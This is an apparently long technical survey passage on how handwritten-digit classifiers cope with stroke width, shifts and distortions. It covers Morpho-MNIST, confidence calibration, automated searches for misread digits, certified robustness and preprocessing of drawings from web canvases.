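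Castro and colleagues change the width by dilating or eroding the enlarged image. Dilation with radius r turns every pixel within r of the ink into ink, which widens a stroke by 2r. Erosion removes a layer of thickness r from each side. The radius is proportional to the digit's measured width, so thinning reduces every digit's stroke width by about 70% and thickening increases it by about 100%. A 3-pixel stroke becomes 0.9 or 6 pixels wide. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extends the method so that a researcher can choose an absolute width. The ratio of the chosen width to the measured width determines the amount of dilation or erosion.

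These operations change more than stroke width. Dilation also lengthens every stroke at its ends, which makes the digit taller. When the strokes of a 20-pixel-high 8 double from 3 pixels to 6, its height grows to 23 pixels and its holes shrink from 5.5 pixels to 2.5. The extra height probably matters little, since the CNN that Jansson and Lindeberg trained on 20-pixel digits lost less than a point at 24 pixels. The smaller holes are a bigger concern because, by the same arithmetic, doubling closes them in any 20-pixel 8 whose strokes are at least 4 pixels wide. Castro and colleagues nevertheless find that most of the thinned and thickened digits look very plausible, and they suggest using them as training data.

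Thinning a digit's strokes can remove most of its ink. For an experiment on labelling individual pixels, *Learning to adapt class-specific features across domains for semantic segmentation* (2020) eroded the MNIST digits, which reduced the average share of the image covered by ink from 14.64% to 5.18%, or from about 115 pixels to 41. Most of those 41 pixels were already ink in the original digit, so for a classifier trained on the original digits, nearly all of the change is missing ink.

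### What the Morpho-MNIST robustness test covers

Although such tools were available, *Morpho-MNIST* does not report how many thin and thick digits a classifier misreads. Its robustness test, in which LeNet-5 lost 5.4 points on altered digits, uses only two local alterations. Swelling stretches the image around a random point on the skeleton, producing a bulge. Fracturing cuts three gaps across the strokes, each 1.5 pixels wide, away from the ends and junctions. Castro and colleagues also ran the test on three other classifiers, with the same mixture of ordinary and altered digits. The last column gives the loss on the altered digits alone, in percentage points.

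| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Mixture | Loss on altered digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-nearest neighbours | 96.25% | 95.22% | 1.5 |
| Support vector machine | 95.71% | 92.47% | 4.9 |
| Fully connected network | 97.97% | 93.15% | 7.2 |
| CNN (LeNet-5) | 98.95% | 95.33% | 5.4 |

The k-nearest-neighbours method compares a digit with stored training images, pixel by pixel, and takes a vote among the five closest. Castro and colleagues suggest that it lost the least because a bulge or a gap affects only a few pixels, so it hardly changes which images are closest. That advantage might well disappear with uniform thickening, which changes pixels along the full length of every stroke. The table therefore doesn't show how the four would rank on thick digits, and the 5.4-point loss doesn't estimate how much worse a CNN would do with a thick brush.

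Other experiments used thinned and thickened digits. One tested whether a network is less certain about strokes thicker than those in its training set. In another, the same four kinds of model learned to estimate a digit's stroke width. The CNN did best, with a typical error of 0.28 pixels. A CNN can thus measure stroke width quite precisely when trained to do so, but a classifier trained only to name digits might still give different answers for the same digit drawn at different widths.

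### Sixty digits from a tablet

The most direct evidence about drawings on a screen comes from a small experiment in *Machine learning with neural networks*, a textbook by Bernhard Mehlig. A CNN trained on MNIST recognised digits from an iPad drawing app very poorly when they were not prepared in the same way as MNIST digits. Preparing them that way raised the accuracy to about 90%, still far below the 98% to 99% that the book's CNNs reach on MNIST.

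The remaining visible difference was the tablet digits' much thinner strokes. Mehlig corrected this with an algorithm from *Moment-Based Image Normalization for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2012). The algorithm uses image moments, which are sums of the ink weighted by powers of its position (the simplest give the centre of mass). A parameter T sets the thickness of the resulting line. MNIST digits measured about 9.7 on this scale, and Mehlig set T to 10 for the tablet digits. These values can't be pixels of the 28×28 image, because the three horizontal strokes of an 8 would then need 30 rows. After the strokes were normalised, a CNN with three convolutional layers misread only two of 60 digits, an accuracy of 96.7%.

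Going from 90% to 97% would remove two thirds of the errors, but the sample is small. The simple interval formula used for larger test sets doesn't work with only two errors, as its lower limit for the error rate is negative. The Wilson interval, which is more suitable for small counts, contains every true accuracy p that satisfies

|58/60 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / 60)

and runs from about 89% to 99%. It includes 90%. Put differently, a classifier that reads 90% of such digits correctly in the long run would get at least 58 out of 60 right about 5% of the time.

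If the 90% also refers to these 60 digits, the comparison is more precise, with about six errors before the correction and two after it. At best, the correction fixed four digits and spoiled none. If it were equally likely to help or to harm, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16, so even this case would not meet the usual threshold of one in 20. The two results may also come from different networks, since the book describes several CNNs and specifies which one it used for the second result but not for the first. If one person drew all the digits, the uncertainty about other people's drawings is larger still.

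Mehlig also calls the comparison rough and says that a better estimate needs many more than 60 digits. The experiment makes thin strokes a plausible cause of the tablet errors, but it doesn't establish how many they caused, partly because redrawing a line at a new thickness can also smooth it, close small gaps and darken faint pixels.

### Thinned Tamil characters

A much larger test, published in October 2026, found only small losses in accuracy. The Tamil benchmark by Preethi and colleagues includes a stroke-thinning corruption, which makes the image black and white, reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide, and then thickens the skeleton with a square brush whose size depends on the severity level. The table compares accuracy on unaltered characters with the average over the five levels.

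| Network | Unaltered | Thinned | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.0% | 0.8 |
| Swin | 97.6% | 96.7% | 0.9 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.0% | 95.8% | 1.2 |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 96.5% | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 96.5% | 1.3 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 96.0% | 1.3 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 93.6% | 2.1 |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 94.9% | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.0% | 2.3 |

Stroke thinning was the least harmful of the ten corruptions for seven of the nine networks. This may be partly because the mild levels don't thin anything. From mildest to most severe, the five levels use brushes 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 pixels wide on a 64×64 image. A 9-pixel stroke takes up 14% of the image's width, about as much as a 4-pixel stroke in an MNIST image. If the original strokes are narrower than that, the mildest level thickens them.

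But the mild levels can explain only part of the result. The last two of the five levels are identical, both with one-pixel strokes, so they contribute two fifths of the average. Unless a network's accuracy rose at some other level, its loss on one-pixel strokes is at most 2.5 times its average loss, or about 2 points for ConvNeXt and just under 6 for GoogLeNet. Even reducing characters to bare skeletons lowered accuracy by less than, or not much more than, MNIST-C's rotation did for some digit CNNs.

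Enlarging the images probably helped. After the thinning, Preethi and colleagues enlarged every image from 64×64 to 224×224 pixels, which widened a one-pixel line to about 3.5 pixels. A 3×3-pixel filter can still fit inside such a line, and the middle of the line keeps its full intensity. The page instead shrinks a thin tablet stroke, which may end up fainter as well as thinner.

The networks were also trained on more varied images than a CNN trained only on MNIST. The photographs used in their pretraining contain lines and edges of many widths. The Tamil characters vary in handwriting and image quality, so some training characters may have had strokes nearly as thin as the altered ones. The random alterations used in training were small rotations, horizontal flips and changes of colour. None of these changed stroke width, so the tolerance must have had another source. The experiment doesn't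 separate the effects of pretraining, varied handwriting and image size. Doing so would require training the same networks with one factor removed at a time.

### Small letters, with altered strokes in training

*Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, from November 2026, tests CNNs without two of these advantages. Its CNNs started from random weights and used 28×28 images from EMNIST Letters, a set of handwritten letters prepared in the same format as MNIST. The standard CNN in the comparison correctly read 95.63% of the 20,800 unaltered test letters, 95.28% after thickening and 94.84% after thinning. Thickening added about 74 errors and thinning about 166. Of the ten alterations tested, which included two-pixel shifts and 10-degree rotation, these two reduced accuracy the most, though each by less than one percentage point.

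Thickening replaced each pixel with the highest value in the 3×3 square around it, which adds a pixel to each side of a stroke, and thinning removed a pixel from each side. A 3-pixel stroke becomes 5 pixels wide when thickened and 1 pixel wide when thinned. Unlike the proportional method in *Morpho-MNIST*, this changes thin strokes by a much larger factor than thick ones, and thinning erases any stroke 2 pixels wide or less. This may be why thinning did more harm. The paper also points out that some letters differ only in a small opening, loop or tail, which thickening can fill in or thinning can delete.

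But the CNN's training included these alterations. Each time a letter was used in training, it had an 11% chance of being thickened and an 11% chance of being thinned, by the same operations as in the test. The developers also chose which version of the network to keep based partly on its accuracy on thickened and thinned letters. The result shows that a small CNN can tolerate a two-pixel change in stroke width, at low resolution and without pretraining, if its training covers that change. A CNN trained only on ordinary MNIST digits, like the ones behind most drawing pages, could lose considerably more accuracy.

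## Confident errors and automated searches for misread drawings

A web page that recognizes hand-drawn digits may misread a visitor's thick 8 and show 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Its developer might want the page to ask for a second attempt instead, or to find such drawings before visitors do. To do either, the developer needs to know what the confidence figure measures.

### Every input gets a digit

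Ordinary software can refuse an input. For example, a function for square roots of positive numbers should report an error when it receives a negative one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that neural networks have no such check. An animal classifier names an animal even when given a picture of a car. A digit classifier calculates ten scores from any 784 numbers and picks the highest, so it names a digit even for a letter, a scribble or a blank canvas. The network has no eleventh output for "not a digit", and MNIST has no images with that label.

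The softmax turns the scores s₀ to s₉ into confidences:

confidence in digit k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

If one score exceeds each of the other nine by a gap g, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + 9e^(−g)).

| Gap between the top score and the others | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

The softmax function computes probabilities from the differences between a classifier's scores. A well-drawn 7 might score 12 for "7" and 6 for every other digit, and a scribble might score −4 for "7" and −10 for the rest. The classifier reports a 98% probability of "7" for both. The scribble's low scores might have shown that it resembles no digit, but the softmax discards that information.

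Gaps can also grow for reasons unrelated to shape. In a linear classifier without constant terms, doubling the darkness of every pixel doubles every score, and therefore every gap. A faint digit with a gap of 3 gets 69% confidence, and the same digit drawn twice as dark gets 98%. Training widens the gaps on MNIST digits because it rewards high confidence in the correct label, but it doesn't limit them on other kinds of input.

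### Confidence when digits turn and move

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether classifiers stay calibrated under distribution shift. They trained LeNet CNNs on MNIST, then rotated the test digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. They also tested the networks on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in many typefaces, where any digit is a wrong answer.

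Several of the methods compared are meant to give better confidences than a plain softmax. Temperature scaling divides all ten scores by a single number, tuned on held-out digits. If the top score leads each of the others by 6, dividing by 2 reduces that lead to 3 and the confidence from 98% to 69%, without changing the answer. An ensemble averages the confidences of ten networks that start from different random weights. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over random draws from those ranges.

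Accuracy fell by similar amounts with every method. The methods differed more in their Brier score, the average squared difference between the ten confidences and the correct answer (1 for the right digit, 0 for the others). Spreading the confidence evenly over the ten digits gives a score of 0.09, while 98% confidence in a wrong digit gives about 0.195, which is more than twice as bad.

Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test digits but not on shifted ones, where nearly every other method except the plain softmax had a better Brier score. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but did best by a wide margin on strongly shifted ones, because it was confidently wrong much less often. Most methods gave confident answers for the letters. SVI's lead may be specific to MNIST, since ensembles generally did best on photographs and text, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking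 of methods on MNIST doesn't carry over to other data.

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) converts the same predictions into sets of digits, each meant to contain the right digit 95% of the time. All seven methods met this target for digits rotated by 15 degrees. At larger angles, every method's sets missed the right digit more often. Beyond about 120 degrees they improved again, presumably because an upside-down 0, 1 or 8 looks much like an upright one. With some methods, the sets grew as digits moved further sideways, so a page could treat a large set as a warning. But only SVI's average set size tracked the amount of shift.

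### Detecting strokes wider than those in training

A page could also check for unfamiliar drawings and leave them unlabelled. Castro and colleagues tested two ways of detecting unfamiliar stroke widths. They mixed ordinary, thinned and thickened MNIST digits, trained only on those with strokes under 3 pixels wide, and tested on digits of every width.

One method runs a LeNet-5 classifier many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off (dropout). It then measures how much the runs disagree:

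disagreement = H(average of the runs) − average of H(each run)

Here H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy, which is zero when all the confidence is on one digit and highest when it is evenly spread. If half the runs put all their confidence on 3 and the other half on 8, the disagreement is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If every run splits its confidence equally between 3 and 8, the disagreement is zero, because the runs all give the same ambiguous prediction.

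The other method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to ten numbers and rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on thin strokes should rebuild thick ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests unfamiliar input.

Castro and colleagues summarise each method by its AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wide-stroked digit gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen thin-stroked one. Suppose three wide digits score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and two thin ones score 0.4 and 0.2. The wide digit scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Dropout disagreement had an AUC of 0.67, so it ranked about one pair in three wrongly. Reconstruction error did better, at 0.85.

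Average disagreement was clearly higher for strokes wider than about 5 pixels, but it didn't jump at 3 pixels. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the test counts a 3.2-pixel stroke as unfamiliar even if the classifier reads the digit easily. A visitor cares more about whether a warning score separates misread digits from correctly read ones, which the AUC figures don't measure.

### The worst of several hundred versions

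The simplest way for a developer to find misread drawings in advance is to make many altered versions of each test digit and count the digit as a failure if the classifier misreads any of them. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions, and rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 5 give 13 angles, for a total of 637 versions per digit. A random test picks one version of each digit and reports the average accuracy. A worst-case test reports the share of digits for which the classifier reads all 637 versions correctly.

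The two results can differ widely. Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of all versions. If all the mistakes fall on the same 5% of digits, worst-case accuracy is 95%. If they are spread evenly, every digit has about 32 misread versions and worst-case accuracy is zero. In general, with N versions per digit and an average error rate of e, the worst-case error rate can be anywhere from e to Ne, capped at 1.

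A visitor who places a digit carelessly draws only one version, so the average is the better guide to what visitors experience.

A search can feasibly try every combination of two shifts and an angle, but not every change of shape. A digit described by 20 movable points has 40 coordinates, and trying just ten values of each would take 10⁴⁰ images. Searches over shapes therefore start from a real digit and adjust it step by step toward a misreading.

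### Editing digits as curves

DeepJanus, a tool that Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced, searches in this way. It first converts an MNIST digit into Bézier curves, the smooth curves of drawing software. A cubic curve has a start point P₀, an end point P₃ and two control points that pull the line towards them:

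B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

where t runs from 0 to 1. Moving P₁ by one pixel moves the middle of the curve (t = ½) by 3/8 of a pixel and leaves both ends in place. Small edits therefore bend the digit smoothly and don't add speckles. The tool converts the edited curves back into a 28×28 image for the classifier.

DeepJanus looks for pairs of nearly identical digits of which the classifier reads one correctly and misreads the other. The search works roughly like this:

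1. Make two copies of a correctly read digit and move a point in one of them.
2. Calculate each copy's margin, which is the confidence in the correct digit minus the highest confidence in any other digit. A negative margin means that the classifier misreads the copy.
3. Favour pairs whose two margins have a small product, since at least one copy is then close to being misread. A pair with one positive and one negative margin gets the best possible value.
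4. Also favour pairs whose members are alike but which differ from the pairs already saved.
5. Save each successful pair. If it closely resembles a saved one, keep only the pair whose members are more alike.
6. Alter the favoured pairs again, replace some of the worst with new ones, and repeat.

For MNIST, the search kept 100 pairs at a time and ran for 4,000 rounds. Riccio and Tonella applied it to two versions of the same CNN, one with 99.11% test accuracy and one deliberately trained badly, with 84.34%. They showed online workers 90 images that each version had misread, nine for each digit, and asked what digit each image represented.

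The workers recognised the original digit in 69 of the 90 images that the better network had misread, and in 82 of the 90 for the worse one. Their average confidence in the digits they recognised, on a scale from −2 to 2, was also lower for the better network's failures, at 0.46 compared with 1.52. The better network thus failed on stranger digits, but about three quarters of its failures were genuine mistakes by this test.

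### A map of the failures

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same curves and margins but arranges the results on a map, with a measurable feature of the digit along each axis, to show what misread digits have in common. To choose the features, three of the researchers rated 630 MNIST digits by eye and looked for calculations that matched their ratings. Boldness is the number of bright pixels (correlation with the ratings 0.67), discontinuity is the total distance between consecutive sections of the digit (0.90), and orientation is the slope of a straight line fitted to the ink (0.43). Boldness is a rougher measure than Castro and colleagues' stroke width, because a longer stroke also has more bright pixels.

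The program repeatedly picks a filled cell of the map at random, makes a small change to the digit in it, and works out which cell the new digit belongs to. If that cell is empty, or if the new digit has a lower margin than the one already there, the program stores the new digit there. Because the program picks cells at random rather than favouring the worst failures, the search spreads across the map.

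Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a CNN with a reported accuracy of 99.8%, starting from 900 fives in the MNIST test set. They ran the search 30 times for each pair of features, for an hour each time. With orientation and boldness as the axes, a run found 7,292 misread digits on average. The other two pairs gave 2,658 and 1,163. In the same time, DeepJanus found 43, and DLFuzz, a tool that adds noise to pixels, found 111.

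These totals exaggerate the difference from DeepJanus, which deliberately discards near-duplicates. It is fairer to count the map cells that contain at least one failure, and DeepHyperion still did best by that measure. It found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features, and for orientation and boldness it found them in over 250 more cells than the next best tool.

The maps show that thin 5s were very likely to be misread when they leaned left or had breaks in the stroke. Bold 5s caused errors when part of the figure closed into a circle, which made them look like a 6 or a 9. Thicker strokes close the holes of an 8 in the same way.

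The map marks a cell as high-risk if the classifier misread more than 80% of the digits generated for it and the lower end of the Wilson interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, eight misread digits out of eight are enough. But many digits in a cell are slightly altered copies of one another, so eight of them provide less evidence than eight independent drawings would. The percentage also describes digits produced by a search for failures, so the classifier may be much less likely to misread a thin, left-leaning 5 drawn by a visitor than its cell suggests. The study also didn't ask people to check the generated digits, and a 5 whose lower curve has closed may have become a 6.

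### When the altered digit is no longer a 5

If a search changes a 5 into a 6, a classifier that answers "6" is right, and the search has found no error. In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella checked how often this happens. Each of five tools altered MNIST 5s to produce 100 images that the classifier no longer read as 5s. Two online workers either named the digit in each image or said that it wasn't a digit, and the study excluded images on which they disagreed.

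| Tool | What it alters | Images recognised as digits | Share of these still read as a 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad | Code of a generative model | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100% | 93% |

Generative models learn to produce new digits that resemble those in MNIST. Nearly all their images looked like digits, but more than 40% no longer looked like a 5, so the classifier may have been right in many of the apparent failures. The objection is therefore serious for these tools but much weaker for DeepJanus.

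DeepJanus's 93% is higher than the 77% from the earlier study of the better network, but the later study used a different classifier and only 5s, and it discarded images that workers disagreed on. DeepJanus's curves suit clean digits on a blank background, and it did far worse on photographs of house numbers. Workers recognised 61% of those images as house numbers, and only 9% of the recognised images kept their original label.

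Human checks are expensive, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes both automatic and manual ones in recent studies. The 2022 study tested two automatic checks based on how well an autoencoder rebuilds an image. Of the 75 DeepXplore digits that workers agreed were legible, the checks accepted only 10 and 15. Both checks also accepted all 18 images that the workers had rejected. The legible digits often had a background that wasn't completely black, which never occurs in MNIST. A page that rejected drawings by reconstruction error could also turn away unusual but readable digits.

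Newer tools mostly rely on generative models and try to limit how far a digit changes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull the code w that describes each digit towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

A ψ of 1 leaves the digit as it is, and smaller values make it more typical. For each setting, human annotators judged 25 candidate failures on MNIST. They accepted 11 as valid with ψ = 1, 20 with ψ = 0.6 and 17 with ψ = 0.5. Lowering ψ below 1 evidently helps, although with only 25 images per setting, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance. The accepted digits were less varied at 0.6 than at 1, so the search became narrower as validity improved.

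Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a real image and move its latent code a controlled distance towards an example of another class. Their tool found more failures than earlier generative tools with the same number of attempts. However, it counts any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, and Duan and colleagues say that such a change may not be an error. Moving a 5 towards a 6 will eventually make "6" the correct answer. The tool can also compare two classifiers on the same image. If they disagree about a legible digit, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody has labelled the image.

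### Proving that a range contains no failure

Even a long search that finds no misread drawings doesn't prove that none exist. Formal verification is an attempt to prove it. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model to produce sheared copies of a digit, with a short list of numbers z controlling the change. They then tried to prove, for a chosen range δ, that the classifier correctly reads every copy with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

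The range contains infinitely many copies, so the method calculates a lower limit for the correct digit's lead over each of the others. If all these limits are above zero, the digit is certified. Exact limits would take too long to compute, so the method replaces some of the curved functions in the networks with regions between straight lines. These regions contain every value the real functions can take, plus some they can't. If this enlarged version contains no failure, the real classifier has none. If it does contain one, the failure may come from the approximation. The method tightens the region around that point and tries again, for up to 20 minutes.

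A proof can fail for a digit that the classifier never misreads. Suppose two hidden units u and v both equal z, which lies between 0 and 1, and the correct digit leads by 0.2 + u − v. The lead is always 0.2, but a method that considers u and v separately has to allow for u = 0 and v = 1, which gives a lead of −0.8, so it can't certify the digit. Wu and colleagues' method is more precise than this, but any remaining imprecision has the same effect.

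They applied it to the first 100 MNIST test digits that a fully connected network classified correctly. The table shows how many were certified for three of their six alterations.

| Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |

When the range for shear doubled, the number of certified digits fell from 76 to 4. The network may misread some sheared copy of some of the other 96, but for others the limits may have been too loose or the time too short to certify them. The table can't show whether shear is more harmful than a change of scale, because δ is a distance inside each generative model and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees or pixels.

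For a given set of digits and a given range of alterations, the results are related as follows:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy found by a search

A longer search can only lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better proof method can only raise the lower bound. If a search finds a legible digit that the classifier misreads, the classifier is brittle at that point. A certificate proves that it isn't brittle within the range covered, but a failed proof doesn't show whether it is. Average accuracy measures how common errors are and is never below the true worst-case accuracy.

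Classifiers with similar average accuracy can have very different certified results. Wu and colleagues compared two networks trained with different methods, which correctly classified 78.7% and 79.5% of the generated sheared digits. At δ = 0.1, the certification method certified 37.0% of 500 digits for the first network and 73.8% for the second. The first network may have more misread versions per digit, or its limits may be looser. Only a search for actual failures could show which explanation is right.

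None of the six alterations changes stroke width on its own. Certifying a classifier against thick or thin strokes in this way would first require training a generative model on pairs of digits that differ only in width. The thinning and thickening operations of Castro and colleagues could produce pairs that come close to this.

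## Correcting the drawing or broadening the training data

When a web page's classifier misreads visitors' drawings, the developer can change either the drawings or the classifier's training. The first approach converts each drawing into an image that resembles an MNIST digit before classifying it. The second trains the classifier on altered digits, so that the training data covers more of the variation in visitors' drawings. Both approaches work with an ordinary network, unlike the shift-tolerant and scale-channel designs described earlier.

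### From canvas to MNIST-style image

The correction procedure is the MNIST recipe with some cleaning before it and two optional steps after it:

1. Match the polarity. MNIST stores ink as high values on a background of zero, so a page with a white canvas has to invert its drawings.
2. Remove specks, by deleting connected pieces of ink below a minimum size.
3. Crop the drawing to its bounding box, which removes its position on the canvas.
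4. Scale the longer side to 20 pixels, using the same factor in both directions. This removes differences in size but scales the stroke width as well.
5. Resample with grey levels, giving each new pixel the average of the area it covers. This reproduces the soft edges of MNIST strokes.
6. Place the centre of mass in the middle of a 28×28 frame.
7. Optionally, remove the slant.
8. Optionally, redraw the strokes at a standard width.

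Each step can go wrong. Polarity is easy to get right on a canvas, where the page's code sets the ink colour, but software that processes a photograph has to separate ink from paper and may mistake a shadow for ink. *BHDD* (2026), a dataset of Burmese digits photographed mostly with phones, was collected with a custom app that let contributors adjust the settings and retake a photo until the extracted digits were clean.

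A speck distorts the input mainly by enlarging the bounding box. Suppose a visitor draws a digit 140 pixels high with a 20-pixel brush and leaves a dot whose lower edge is 60 pixels below it. The box is now 200 pixels high, so the digit is scaled to a height of 14 pixels instead of 20, with strokes 2 pixels wide instead of 2.9. The dot affects centring much less. If the digit's line is twice as long as the digit is high, the dot contains about 5% of the ink and moves the centre of mass by only 0.6 pixels.

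Deleting too much is also a risk. Kusari (2026), in *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing*, keeps only the largest connected piece of each character. If the bar of the earlier 7 doesn't quite touch the stem, this rule deletes 24 of the digit's 60 ink pixels and leaves a 1. *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (2025) describes boxes from automatic detectors that cut off parts of a character or include fragments of its neighbours. It also notes that a character's apparent size after cropping and resizing depends on how tight its box was.

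Kusari's method also brings every digit to a standard size, yet its accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.7% to 92.3% for digits shrunk to three quarters of their size and to 58.2% at half size. This is probably because the test digits had already lost detail in the 28×28 frame before the method enlarged them. A web page can avoid this loss by cropping the full-resolution canvas before shrinking it. If the software shrinks the canvas by copying one pixel from each 10×10 block, a horizontal line 5 pixels wide vanishes at half of its possible positions. Averaging each block preserves the line but turns it grey.

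To remove slant, the software measures how far the ink drifts sideways from row to row:

k = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) I(x,y) / Σ (y − ȳ)² I(x,y)

where (x̄, ȳ) is the centre of mass and I is the intensity. It then moves each row sideways by −k(y − ȳ). For a 7 whose vertical stem hangs from the right-hand end of its bar, k is about 0.30, although nothing in the digit is slanted. The correction tilts the stem by about 17 degrees. This is harmless if the training digits went through the same step, but MNIST digits keep their slant, so a developer who adds the step has to apply it to the training set and retrain.

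Redrawing thin strokes at a standard width can close small loops, such as the holes of an 8. Thinning can't reopen a filled loop, because the skeleton has no hole to go around. Mehlig's experiment with 60 tablet digits suggests that standardizing stroke width is worthwhile, but the experiment is too small to be conclusive.

Unlike a scanner, a drawing page can record the path of the pen. In the 2012 report with the 35-network MNIST result, Cireşan and colleagues also classified Chinese characters stored as lists of pen coordinates. They drew each character from its coordinates, resized the image and blurred it slightly. The error over 3,755 characters was 5.6%, compared with 6.5% on a separate set of scanned characters. A digit page could also scale the path before drawing it with a pen of standard width. The 70-pixel drawing from the canvas example, which ordinary scaling leaves with 5.7-pixel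 strokes, would then have the same stroke width as any other digit. The Chinese result shows that drawing from coordinates works well in general, but it doesn't show how many digit errors scaling the path first would prevent.

### Letters in the cells of a form

Finding the edges of the ink is trivial on a blank canvas, but Grabowski (2023), in *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks*, worked with exam sheets on which students write capital letters into a printed table. His CNN, trained on letters and digits from EMNIST, correctly read 89.0% of the EMNIST test characters but 44.5% of the letters from the exams. The main visible difference between the exam letters and the EMNIST characters was size, because students seldom filled the whole cell.

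Grabowski decided against the obvious correction, cropping each letter more tightly, because leftover cell borders and accidental dots would have interfered with it. Instead, he shrank the training letters by random factors of up to 3, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The exam letters were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from training.

He later tried tight crops after all, using a neural network that locates objects in an image. It found 2,634 of the 2,646 letters, but the CNN classified only 1,733 of them correctly, or 66%. The crops were the right size but often included bright lines from the table, which EMNIST letters never have. This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one for shrunken training letters, which excludes letters that students had written outside the cells. Counting every letter, accuracy was 70.7% with shrunken training letters and 65.5% with tight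 crops.

Grabowski trained his final system on artificial forms. He pasted EMNIST letters into scans of empty tables at random positions, stretched them, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and thinned their strokes. A single network then located and read the letters, getting 84.5% of all letters right. To correct some of the remaining errors, he added specially produced handwriting: 240 examples of an F that looks like a T with an extra stroke, and 250 crossed-out letters. Accuracy rose to 88.3%, but the increase doesn't measure the effect of the added handwriting alone, because he had also switched to a capitals-only version of EMNIST, which removed the confusion between the letter O and the digit 0.

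### Networks that learn to align

A fixed procedure needs rules for finding the digit. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, let a network learn this instead. A spatial transformer is a module that sits in front of the classifier and has three parts. A small localisation network takes the image and outputs a few numbers that describe a transformation. A grid generator uses them to calculate, for each pixel of the output, which point of the input to read. A sampler reads the values. In the simplest version, the numbers are a scale s and a shift (tₓ, tᵧ), and the rule is

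x_in = s·x_out + tₓ,  y_in = s·y_out + tᵧ

with coordinates from −1 to 1 across the frame. Say a digit fills half the frame's height and its middle lies at (0.4, −0.3). With s = 0.5 and that point as the shift, the output's centre reads from (0.4, −0.3) and its corner (1, 1) reads from (0.9, 0.2). The digit comes out centred and twice as large. A version with six numbers can also rotate and slant.

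Most of these points fall between pixels, so the sampler takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This average changes gradually as s and the shift change, so the localisation network can learn from the classifier's mistakes without anyone labelling where the digits are.

Jaderberg and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled them by factors of 0.7 to 1.2 and placed them at random in a 42×42 frame. Adding a spatial transformer module cut a fully connected network's error from 5.2% to 0.8% and a CNN's from 0.8% to 0.5%. When fragments of other digits cluttered a larger frame, the module cut the CNN's error from 3.5% to 1.7%. But all these networks were trained on digits distorted in the same way as the test digits. The module needs this broadened training data to learn its corrections, and the same data was enough for the CNN without the module to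 reach 0.8% error on the uncluttered digits.

According to Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, nothing guarantees that the pose a spatial transformer predicts is right. They also proved that modules placed deeper in a network, where they move feature maps instead of the image, can undo a shift but not, in general, a rotation or a change of size. If an image of a W is turned upside down, the feature map for M responds instead, and moving values within each map can't transfer that response back to the map for W.

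### Searching for the most typical version

Several recent methods leave the classifier unchanged and search for the transformation that makes each new image look most like the training data. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty ways of scoring how typical an image looks and nine ways of searching. The scoring method that worked best on MNIST used the distance between the network's features for the image and those for the nearest training digits.

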